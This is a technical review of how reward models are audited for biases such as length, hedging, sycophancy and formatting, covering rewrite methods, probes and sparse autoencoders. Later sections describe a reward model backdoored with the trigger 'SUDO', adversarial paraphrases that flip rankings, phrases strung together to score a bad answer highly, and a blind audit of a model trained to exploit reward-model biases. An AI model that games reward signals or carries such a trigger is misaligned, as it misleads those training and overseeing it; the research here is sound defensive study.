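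Comparing the average scores of existing answers that hedge and those that don't takes less work than editing answers, but it measures a correlation, which can be wrong about the size of an effect and even its direction. Suppose a reward model subtracts one point from any answer with typos and gives no weight to tone. If half of the angry answers contain typos and only a tenth of the friendly ones do, friendly answers will score 0.4 points higher on average, however large the sample, even though making an answer friendlier wouldn't raise its score.

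### Rewriting twice

Editing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so auditors usually have a language model do it. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues told GPT-4o to change one attribute of an answer and nothing else. But it also tended to correct typos, whatever the instruction, so the edited answer differed from the original in two ways.

Their remedy is to rewrite the answer a second time, restoring the original attribute, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Both have passed through GPT-4o, so both have clean spelling. For an answer that had the attribute to begin with,

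effect = score after two rewrites − score after one rewrite

For an answer that lacked it, the signs are reversed. Averaging over many answers gives the reward model's average reliance on the attribute.

Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6, so the correct estimate is zero. Across the dataset, the more typos the researchers added, the further the simple comparison and the single rewrite moved from zero, while the double rewrite stayed close to it.

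The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effects of everything else. The first assumption sometimes fails. When asked to make a positive answer negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what a degree in criminal justice can do into a list of what it cannot do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. Only the negative version was false, so the second rewrite could not cancel the error, and some of the apparent reliance on tone may be reliance on truth.

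Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models of the time and found a much smaller effect of length than the simple comparison had suggested. They conclude that much of the reported "length bias" may come from other properties of long answers. One of these models was meant to fix the length bias of another. It had improved less than it seemed to, according to the double-rewrite measure, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

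### What people choose when one thing changes

Editing an attribute shows whether a reward model relies on it, but not whether it should. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares reward models' preferences with human judgments of the same edited pairs. The study covered length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o produced the pairs by double rewriting, and three people judged each pair. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same Skywork preference data.

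They report skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the attribute, and miscalibration, the share in which it disagrees with the majority of the three judges. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five attributes and the preference models tested.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They also scored the vaguer version higher in about 61% of pairs. They favored lists most strongly, in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. A reward model that relies heavily on formatting can therefore still match human preferences.

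Reward models can match people's overall rate and still disagree with them on individual pairs. For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was slightly below the human rate of about 50%, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. For jargon, they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. Independent choices made at the jargon rates above would disagree on 49% of pairs, so the reward models were no better than chance at identifying the pairs in which people minded the jargon.

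The human verdicts on individual pairs are unreliable for length and sycophancy, however. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often the judges agreed, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, or a little less if some of them called a tie. The judges averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. No reward model could match such votes well, so its disagreement with the judges on single pairs is weak evidence about these two attributes. The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable, because random votes would be unlikely to produce a rate of 33.7% over 89 usable pairs.

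Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers themselves judged that attribute. The edit also changed more than vagueness. In the published example, the vague answer is written as short labelled points and the specific answer in ordinary paragraphs, and the reward models strongly favoured lists. The instructions for the vague version also included covering a wider range of topics. A reward model might therefore have scored the vague answers higher because of their layout or breadth.

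Like φ, skew counts wins and ignores their size. When two answers have the same content, a 0.01-point bonus for lists would be enough to produce a skew of 100%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) includes an example in which a reward model gave −3.031 to a long, well-formatted and false explanation of why leaves change colour, and −3.047 to a short and correct one. A count of wins records this as a failure. The correct answer should have scored far higher, but under the Bradley–Terry formula these scores give the false answer only a 50.4% chance of being preferred.

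Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. The labels favoured the list in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it. The models' 47.5% for jargon is below the rate in the training labels, so the researchers' suggestion that reward models amplify such imbalances may hold for lists but does not hold for jargon. The gap on jargon seems to arise mainly because people dislike jargon more when it is the only difference between two answers.

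Extra labels helped without any increase in model size. The team added an unwanted attribute to rejected answers from the training data, then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 pairs containing these altered answers per attribute, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs. Skew fell by 15 points for length, 26 for jargon and 30 for vagueness, and scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, while changes for the other three attributes were within the margin of error. As with the ties between hotels, pairs that contradict a shortcut supplied information that the original labels lacked. Increasing model size to 27 billion parameters had not made up for that missing information.

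An audit of this kind covers only the attributes that someone thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for others. A language model proposes attributes that might explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. The method keeps an attribute only if people had preferred the lower-scored answer, and if adding the attribute to that answer and removing it from the higher-scored one both shift the scores as predicted.

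### Long answers, hedged answers and mistaken users

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models using questions with known answers, so it didn't need human judges. Three of the models came from Skywork, one built on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and two on Qwen3 (8 billion and 0.6 billion). The fourth was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth was an older, smaller model built on DeBERTa, a network designed to analyze text rather than generate it.

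To test the effect of length, they had a language model solve school mathematics problems many times, then picked one right and one wrong solution to each problem. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They also had the model expand each right solution, to an average of 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the right solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the right one had been expanded.

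| Reward model | Concise right answer beats wrong answer | Verbose right answer beats wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and it rewarded verbosity. The four newer models could distinguish them, but all four penalised verbosity enough that they chose wrong answers more often. Fein and colleagues think attempts to remove length bias from the training data overcorrected.

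For the same reward models, the correlation between length and score could mislead an auditor into concluding that they reward length. On the answers in RewardBench 2, all four newer models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The models may treat length differently on these answers, which cover many subjects besides mathematics, but it is also likely that the longer answers were better.

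Using only a single rewrite weakens the length test. The verbose solutions had passed through the language model once more than the concise ones, so any errors or odd phrasing from that extra pass would count as an effect of length.

The hedging test is cleaner, because the edit only adds a fixed opening, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. Across four sets of questions, hedging the right answer made it lose to a wrong one more often, which lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. The newer models also usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged, but this varied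 between question sets. On the mathematics questions, they preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in at most 5.6% of cases, while on another set the AllenAI model preferred it in 62.6%.

To test sycophancy, the researchers added a sentence to the question giving the user's suggested answer. They kept only the questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, to rule out errors the model would have made anyway. The reward models switched to the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

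DeBERTa had the highest rate, but it chose the right answer only 60% of the time when the user had suggested that answer. Adding any sentence to the question may have disturbed its scores. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and Goldberg (2026) warn about this problem in general. They found that changing a patient's gender in medical exam questions altered 14.9% of a language model's answers, but they do not conclude that the model was especially sensitive to gender, because every edit also changes the wording in incidental ways. An audit of sycophancy would be more convincing if it included a neutral sentence of similar length as a control.

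### The same training at 0.6 and 8 billion parameters

The two Skywork-Qwen models went through the same reward training, so comparing them is a small scaling test.

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a wrong user | 43.1% | 23.7% |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | 30.6 points | 23.1 points |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer is verbose | 11.8 points | 13.9 points |
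| Variation in accuracy with the position of the right option (standard deviation, average of four sets) | 9.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Average strength of correlation with a language model's style | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Agreement with users who were wrong fell on all four sets of questions, which is the best evidence for convergence in this audit. Two data points are far too few to support a forecast, but if agreement kept falling by the same proportion with each thirteenfold increase in model size, it would reach one case in twenty at about 7 trillion parameters. The real curve could be steeper or level off.

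The fall may also overstate the change in reliance, for the same reason that a fall in φ can. The larger model may score right answers further above wrong ones, so that the same bonus for agreement reverses fewer of them. If these margins follow half of a normal curve, making them 1.9 times as wide would reduce the rate from 43.1% to 23.7% with no change in the bonus. Reporting the average change in score alongside the share of switched answers would show whether the bonus itself had shrunk.

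Verbosity reduced the larger model's accuracy slightly more than the smaller model's. Yet the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 was lower for the larger model (0.30) than for the smaller one (0.47). φ could likewise have fallen for the WorldPM models even if their reliance did not.

The last row of the table concerns a bias that Fein and colleagues were the first to describe in this form, a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers from 24 language models and measured how predictable each answer was to each of ten language models. Let s be the average log-probability that a language model gives to an answer, per byte of text. Then

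style score = s for this language model − median s for the other nine

A high score means the answer is more typical of this language model than of the others. The researchers correlated these scores with the reward and averaged the absolute values of the ten correlations. The averages for the five reward models were between 0.08 and 0.12.

Some individual correlations were stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.37 for the smaller Skywork-Qwen model and 0.24 for the larger. The reward models did not simply favour their own base model, since the smaller Skywork-Qwen model was built from Qwen3 0.6B but had a correlation of −0.05 with its style.

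This measure is only correlational, because nobody edited the style of the answers. Answers that resemble Qwen2.5 7B's may be better than answers that resemble those of the older Llama 2 models, in which case a sound reward model would show the same pattern. Quality cannot explain everything, because DeBERTa rewarded the Llama 2 style and the Skywork models penalised it. But the near-constant average across models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters is weaker evidence for persistence than the results of editing length and hedging.

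The Skywork-Llama and AllenAI reward models both start from Llama 3.1 8B but differ in their reward training. Skywork-Llama agreed with wrong users in 31% of cases, and the AllenAI model did so in 58%. This 27-point gap is larger than the 19-point change associated with a thirteenfold increase in model size.

### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. They needed to find where each attribute appears in h, the list of numbers from which the reward model computes its score. To do this they used a difference-of-means probe. They collected h for a set of hedged answers and for the same answers without the hedge, averaged each set and subtracted:

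p = (average h with the attribute − average h without it), scaled to length 1

The result is a direction in the space of the model's activity. They then removed the part of h that lies along it, an operation called null-space projection:

new h = h − (p·h) p

Because the score is w·h + b, this edit changes the score by −(p·h)(w·p), where p·h measures how strongly the answer shows the attribute and w·p measures the attribute's weight in the score.

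In an invented example, h has two numbers, the first for correctness and the second for hedging, and w = (3, −2). A hedged right answer with h = (2, 1) scores 4, and a direct wrong answer with h = (1.5, 0) scores 4.5. Removing the second direction raises the hedged answer's score to 6 and leaves the other at 4.5, so the right answer now scores higher.

| Reward model | Effect of verbosity on accuracy, before and after | Loss of accuracy from hedging, before and after |
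|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2, +0.8 | 9.4, −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | −11.8, −3.0 | 30.6, −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | −13.9, −3.1 | 23.1, 1.8 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | −7.5, −5.5 | 27.1, 0.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −25.0, −6.4 | 22.6, 0.5 |

The projection almost eliminated the hedging penalty, and it removed most of the effect of verbosity in every model except Skywork-Llama. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point. The effect of position was harder to remove. The projection made a large difference for DeBERTa, but the smaller Skywork-Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics questions still varied by 16.0 points with the position of the right option, compared with 17.2 before.

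The hedging probe came from a single stock phrase, but it also affected other kinds of hedging. In 257 cases from RewardBench 2 where it changed the preferred answer, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as expressing more uncertainty (3.3 out of 10, compared with 2.4).

After the removal, the reward models usually preferred a direct answer on questions they could answer, and they preferred a hedged answer more often on questions they got wrong. So h contained information about which questions a model could answer, but the flat penalty on hedging had outweighed it. This supports the part of the convergence claim about the right information being present in a pretrained network. It also shows that reward training had left the score depending on the wrong thing, even though a simple change to the weights would have corrected it.

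### Why sycophancy stays

The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues built a probe from answers that agreed with the user and answers that did not, and removed the probe's direction. In the larger Skywork-Qwen model, on a mixed set of reasoning tasks called BigBench, agreement with wrong users fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, correct suggestions helped only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. With the AllenAI model on mathematics, both measures got worse. Agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and correct suggestions helped 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%.

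To find out why, the researchers trained a classifier on h and measured how often it ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For length, the classifier reached 0.84 to 1.00, and after they removed one direction it mostly fell close to chance. For sycophancy, the classifier had to tell agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, and it reached only 0.49 to 0.77. The two kinds of agreement therefore look much alike in h, and removing what they share removes both.

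Part of this trade-off would arise in any reward model. When a model lacks the information to determine the correct answer, the user's suggestion is evidence, and a person in the same position might reasonably defer to it. A score that ignored agreement altogether would lose that benefit. The ideal reward model would favor agreement only when it lacked the information to evaluate the answer independently, which depends on a combination of features rather than a single direction.

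Scale may help with this. The classifier's result rose from 0.57 in the smaller Skywork-Qwen model to 0.77 in the larger, so the larger model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement better. Its reward score does not yet make full use of the distinction.

The last layer may also be a poor place to intervene. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement at every layer of a language model. They were nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a cosine of about 0.07, but moved closer together from layer 30 onward. An earlier intervention might therefore separate the two kinds of agreement where a later one cannot. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering a language model's internal activity sharply reduced sycophantic agreement, while agreement with correct statements of difficult facts stayed above 70%. The steering direction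 overlapped almost equally with the activity for both kinds of agreement, so geometry alone does not explain why the effect was selective. Neither study tested reward models.

*BiasReducer* reports a more hopeful result. It uses a method related to the sparse autoencoder to find several attributes, including sycophancy, and prepares a separate edit of w for each. It then chooses the edits that matter most for a given set of answers. Policies trained on an edited 7-billion-parameter reward model were less sycophantic and less wordy, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged their answers to be similar in quality. However, an overall quality rating could miss a loss of helpful agreement, which is the damage Fein and colleagues found.

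### When the attribute is a good reason

The edits in these audits are approximations. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes perfect counterfactual versions of a text as intractable. Length, for example, is hard to change without also changing content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, a short answer about exercise becomes longer by naming jogging and cycling, recommending 30 minutes a day and mentioning cortisol. Some of this is padding, but some is advice a reader could use. A reward model that prefers the longer version may be responding to the advice.

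Corrections for length have the same problem. Shinoda and colleagues applied a simple length penalty to FsfairX, the reward model in the example about leaves. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the shorter answer was better, and fell only from 95.1% to 93.5% where the longer answer was better. A stronger correction did more harm. When they subtracted the smooth curve of score against length that Zeyu Huang and colleagues had proposed, accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, rose from 49.8% to 80.1%. On the easy pairs, where the better answer has the more attractive style, it fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3% because the correction introduced about as many errors as it removed, which a test made up only of hard pairs would not have revealed.

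A reward model has good reason to prefer a hedged answer when the doubt is justified. Fein and colleagues tested this by attaching "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checking whether the reward model favoured high confidence more often on questions it got right. For the larger Skywork-Qwen model, the rank correlation between favouring high confidence and being right was 0.18. It rose to 0.39 when they removed the directions for stated confidence, and fell to 0.01 when they subtracted one and a half times as much. In Skywork-Llama, the correlation began at 0.35. Removing half left it unchanged, and removing all lowered it to 0.13. That model's weight on confidence had been partly a bias and partly an accurate reflection of which questions it got right.

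## Looking inside: which features the reward score uses

Edits reveal a shortcut only if an auditor or a language model has already proposed it as a candidate. The token search used on Llama and Gemma doesn't require anyone to guess the shortcut first, but it is limited to very short answers.

Researchers can instead start from h, the network's internal activity, and examine what it contains and which parts affect the score. A linear probe is little help here because researchers have to choose in advance what it detects. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which finds recurring patterns in h without labels, and name the patterns afterwards.

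### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in h rarely stands for a single concept. A network seems to represent far more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many numbers. The directions overlap, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. An autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a common version that works in four steps:

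1. Run text through the language model and record its activity x at one layer.
2. Multiply x by a large matrix to get a strength for each of many possible features. Their model with 8 billion parameters has 4,096 numbers in x and 65,536 features.
3. Keep the largest strengths, here 192 of them, and set all the others to zero.
4. Rebuild x by adding up the directions of the surviving features, each multiplied by its strength.

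Training adjusts the matrix and the directions so that the rebuilt x is as close as possible to the original. Because so few features can be active at once, each one is most useful if it captures something that recurs in text, such as arithmetic or an apology. Researchers interpret a feature by collecting the passages where it is strongest and asking a language model to describe them. This description is a guess and isn't used in the calculation.

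In an ordinary reward model, the score is w·h + b. Nadaf points out that if the autoencoder is applied to the last layer, a feature with strength z and direction f adds about z(w·f) to the score. This is approximate because the autoencoder never reconstructs the original activity exactly, and whatever it misses can also affect the score.

### From decodable to complete

Claims about internal features range from weak to strong, and each level of evidence leaves something open.

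| Evidence | How researchers get it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is decodable | Read it off the network's activity | The score may ignore it |
| It correlates with the score | Compare its strength in high- and low-scoring answers | Something that accompanies it may be responsible |
| Changing it changes the score | Remove or add it inside the network | Other features may matter more |
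| The features found account for most of the score | Rebuild the score from them, or remove them all | Their names may be wrong |

A component's contribution to a reward score can be a poor guide to its causal effect, even when the contributions add up exactly to the score. Nadaf split the scores of two reward models, each with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters, into contributions from the components of each layer. He then replaced a component's activity on one answer with its activity on the other answer in the pair and measured how much the score changed. If contributions were a good guide to causal effects, both measurements would rank the components in much the same order. Over about 695 pairs per model, the average rank correlation was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

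A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. One component contributes 2 points to the reward score, but removing it has no effect because a later component then adds the same 2 points. Another component contributes nothing directly, but supplies information that later layers turn into 3 points. Ranking the components by direct contribution puts the first one higher, even though removing the second would change the score more. Nadaf suspects that this kind of redundancy explains the result.

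### A reward built from named features

Zhang and colleagues get around the problem by building a reward model that leaves no room for such compensation. Their design, SARM, cuts the language model off at its middle layer, puts the autoencoder there and computes the score directly from the features:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

They trained the autoencoder on general web text and froze it. Next they trained the weights w, together with the layers below the autoencoder, on about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork. Removing a feature changes the score by exactly its strength times its weight.

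GPT-4o named the features. The table uses three of the published names and weights, with invented strengths for two answers to a question.

| Feature | Weight | Strength in A | Points in A | Strength in B | Points in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | 1,000 | +0.80 | 1,000 | +0.80 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | +1.41 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | 0 | 0 | 500 | −0.44 |
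| Total | | | 0.80 | | 1.77 |

B leads by 0.97 points, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 73% chance of being preferred. Setting the weight on ethical considerations to zero lowers B's score to 0.36 and makes A the favourite, at 61%, so that one feature decided the outcome. A real score is harder to interpret because up to 192 features contribute to it.

Zhang and colleagues made this kind of change by multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Good answers to safety questions then scored higher, while the scores of other answers hardly changed. The score therefore depends on the feature, although the formula almost guarantees this. SARM reaches the highest level of evidence because its features' contributions add up to the whole score. But many of the features have no description, so listing their contributions explains little.

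The design did not reduce accuracy. A SARM with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model nearly twice its size. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a random matrix of the same dimensions, the score fell to 68.4. This mildly supports the convergence claim, because features learned from ordinary text, without preference labels, were a good basis for judging answers.

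### When the name is wrong

Whether B deserved its 1.41 points depends on what the "ethical considerations" feature detects. One of the published passages for that feature is a warning against asking for sensitive information by email. Another is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If a polite closing line is enough to activate the feature, a policy can earn the points without considering ethics. The passages for "calculations and programming" include a line that announces a final answer in a box and a sentence about making code easier to maintain. The sentence about code also appears among the passages for "general advice", a different feature. SARM reads its features at the last token of an answer, so several of them may well respond mainly to how answers end.

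Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's activity for 2,000 pieces of written reasoning, half of which had earned high rewards in reinforcement learning and half low ones. A small set of features split the two groups into clean clusters, and these could easily be mistaken for features of good reasoning.

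The researchers then checked what else separated the high-reward texts from the low-reward ones. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the others. The high-reward texts were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. One classifier used only length, the presence of a box and whether the reasoning section had been closed. It ranked a random high-reward text above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time, though this estimate is rough. A classifier that used word frequencies reached 75% on texts held back for testing. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly detect whether a solution is finished.

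An unfinished solution does deserve a lower reward, so completeness isn't purely a shortcut. But a complete solution can still have faulty reasoning and a wrong answer in the box. The evidence is only correlational. The study also examined a language model whose texts somebody else had scored, so it cannot show what any reward model relies on.

Names that designers choose in advance can also be misleading. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, which gives each answer 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and verbosity. A small network then sets how much each score counts, based on the prompt. Most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so a high "helpfulness" score partly reflected wordiness.

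As a remedy, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the correlation vanished on one dataset. Like other corrections fitted to a fixed set of answers, this one may fail on a policy's own. (Even the list of names can go astray. One informal audit tested ArmoRM's scores for "engagement" and "relevance", neither of which is among the 19 objectives in the developers' published code, so its results are hard to use.)

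### Safety features that pick out training pairs

Features can also help to find the training examples that taught a reward model something. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs concerned with safety, and then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on their activity. For each feature they added up its strength over all the preferred answers (P) and all the rejected ones (R), and computed

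contrast = (P − R) / (P + R + C)

C is the average of P + R over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. With P = 300, R = 100 and C = 100, the contrast is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the strongest contrast for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating.

The feature ranked first had a contrast of +0.59, and GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harm. A positive contrast means the feature is more active in the preferred answers, which are the safe ones. The feature may respond to harmful subjects in general, which a refusal also has to mention.

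Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to score every pair for how clearly its label favoured safety. They flipped the labels of the highest-scoring 5%, trained new reward models and tested them on the original RewardBench. For comparison, they also flipped the labels of random pairs, and of pairs chosen by the gap between the reward model's scores.

| How they chose the 5% of labels to flip | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
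|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels flipped | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| By gap in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Flipping 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy by 9 points in the smaller model and 8 in the larger. Deleting the 4% of pairs that scored lowest raised it by 1.9 and 1.6 points, respectively.

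The features can evidently be used to identify labels that teach the model safety without affecting its other abilities. But this is correlational evidence about the reward model, since the researchers changed its training data rather than the features inside it. A plain text search for refusals might have found many of the same pairs, and the comparison methods did not include one. The results also provide little evidence about convergence, although the harm was almost equal at both model sizes. The flipped labels marked the unsafe answer as better, so a model that learned this preference was following its labels rather than taking a shortcut.

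### Paraphrases, stock phrases and a backdoor

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) goes further and changes the features themselves. The researchers began with pairs from Anthropic's data on harmless dialogue that a reward model ranked correctly, and tried to reverse the ranking in three ways:

- **Paraphrases.** They located the words to which the score was most sensitive and had GPT-4o reword them, up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the ranking flipped.
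- **Stock phrases.** They added a warning to the better answer, such as a note that it may be harmful or misleading, and an endorsement to the worse one.
- **A backdoor.** One of the reward models had learned from data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences.

| Reward model | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by stock phrases | Flipped by backdoor |
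|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion parameters | 41.0% | 36.0% | not applicable |
| Skywork-Qwen, 4 billion | 37.8% | 33.1% | not applicable |
| Beaver, 7 billion | 53.2% | 76.0% | not applicable |
| Poisoned model, 7 billion | 30.7% | 26.6% | 92.5% |

These models depend less on wording in everyday use than the first two columns suggest, because a search that keeps rewording until it succeeds will flip far more pairs than an ordinary paraphrase would. The changes are also not always neutral. A warning that an answer may be misleading gives a reader some reason to trust it less, and one of the published paraphrases turns a counsellor's careful sentence into one that starts with "Wow".

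To look for causes, the researchers trained an autoencoder on each reward model and picked the 200 features that strengthened most in response to the altered text. They switched these off and counted how many flipped pairs returned to the correct order. For the poisoned model, they also tested 200 random features, a control that many similar studies omit.

| Cause of the flip | Restored by switching off the selected features | Restored by switching off random features |
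|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Stock phrases | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Paraphrases | 35.4% | 34.8% |

For the backdoor, this is strong causal evidence, because switching off the selected features undid nearly all of the damage and switching off random ones did not. The evidence is weaker for stock phrases, and there is none for paraphrases, where random features did equally well. Random features probably restored so many paraphrase pairs because the search had stopped as soon as the ranking flipped, leaving the two answers so close that any small disturbance could reverse the ranking again.

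Yet in the same poisoned model, a classifier that used the autoencoder's features could tell paraphrased pairs from originals with 92.7% accuracy. The features that became more active with paraphrasing were not what had moved the score. The classifier may have partly detected GPT-4o's own style, since in Skywork-Llama, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead.

Switching features off can also do harm. In Skywork-Qwen, removing the 200 features selected for paraphrases lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%, so the model had been using them for legitimate judgments too.

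### Searching without knowing the answer

In the backdoor experiment, the researchers selected the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger word, so they had to know the trigger. Auditors in a real case would not have this advantage. Internal checks are promising mainly because they might find a shortcut without such a hint.

An early informal experiment partly identified the features used by a reward model built on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Autoencoders found some 32,000 features in each of six layers. A quick approximation narrowed these down to the 300 most likely to affect the score, and the experimenter then removed them one at a time to see how the score changed. Some of the shortcuts this revealed would have been hard to guess. Web addresses and repeated text lowered the score. An exchange of "Thank you" and "No problem" raised it, as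 did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. The experimenter strung such phrases together to write a bad answer that scored well.

Removing features showed that they affected the score. In one preferred answer, switching off a feature that responded to "I don't know" raised the score of 4.79 by 1.2 points. But removing several related features at once often left much of the score gap between a good and a bad phrase unexplained, so the features found did not account for most of the score. The search also covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, and the model is old and weak by today's standards.

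Anthropic ran a blind test in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden aim, which was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. This included exploiting invented biases that the model had read about in planted documents. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three found it, using autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

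This is better evidence than any experiment in which the investigators know what to look for. It doesn't show how much the autoencoders helped, because the successful teams had other tools and the planted documents described the biases plainly. No such documents would exist for a natural shortcut, such as a slight preference for confident tone. The audited model was also a policy, not a reward model. A blind audit of a reward model would have to plant a shortcut in the preference labels and give the trained model to people who didn't know what the shortcut was.

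### What the labels already contained

When an audit finds a shortcut, it matters whether the labellers shared the preference or the reward model added it. The GPT-J model's dislike of web addresses came at least partly from its data. In training pairs where only one answer contained an address beginning with "https", people rejected that answer 940 times and chose it 199 times. The imbalance was much smaller for "I don't know", with 230 rejections and 165 choices.

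Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find such regularities without guessing them first. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. An autoencoder then learned 32 features of these differences for each dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model described the features, and the researchers estimated how each one changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. The method doesn't use a reward model, so its results describe only the preference labels.

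| Source of the labels | What one answer does and the other does not | Change in its chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where visitors compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
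| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |

On average, these short lists achieved about two thirds of a 3-billion-parameter reward model's improvement over guessing on the same labels. Further shortcuts could account for some of the remaining third. Movva and colleagues note that the features correlate with people's choices but may not have caused them.

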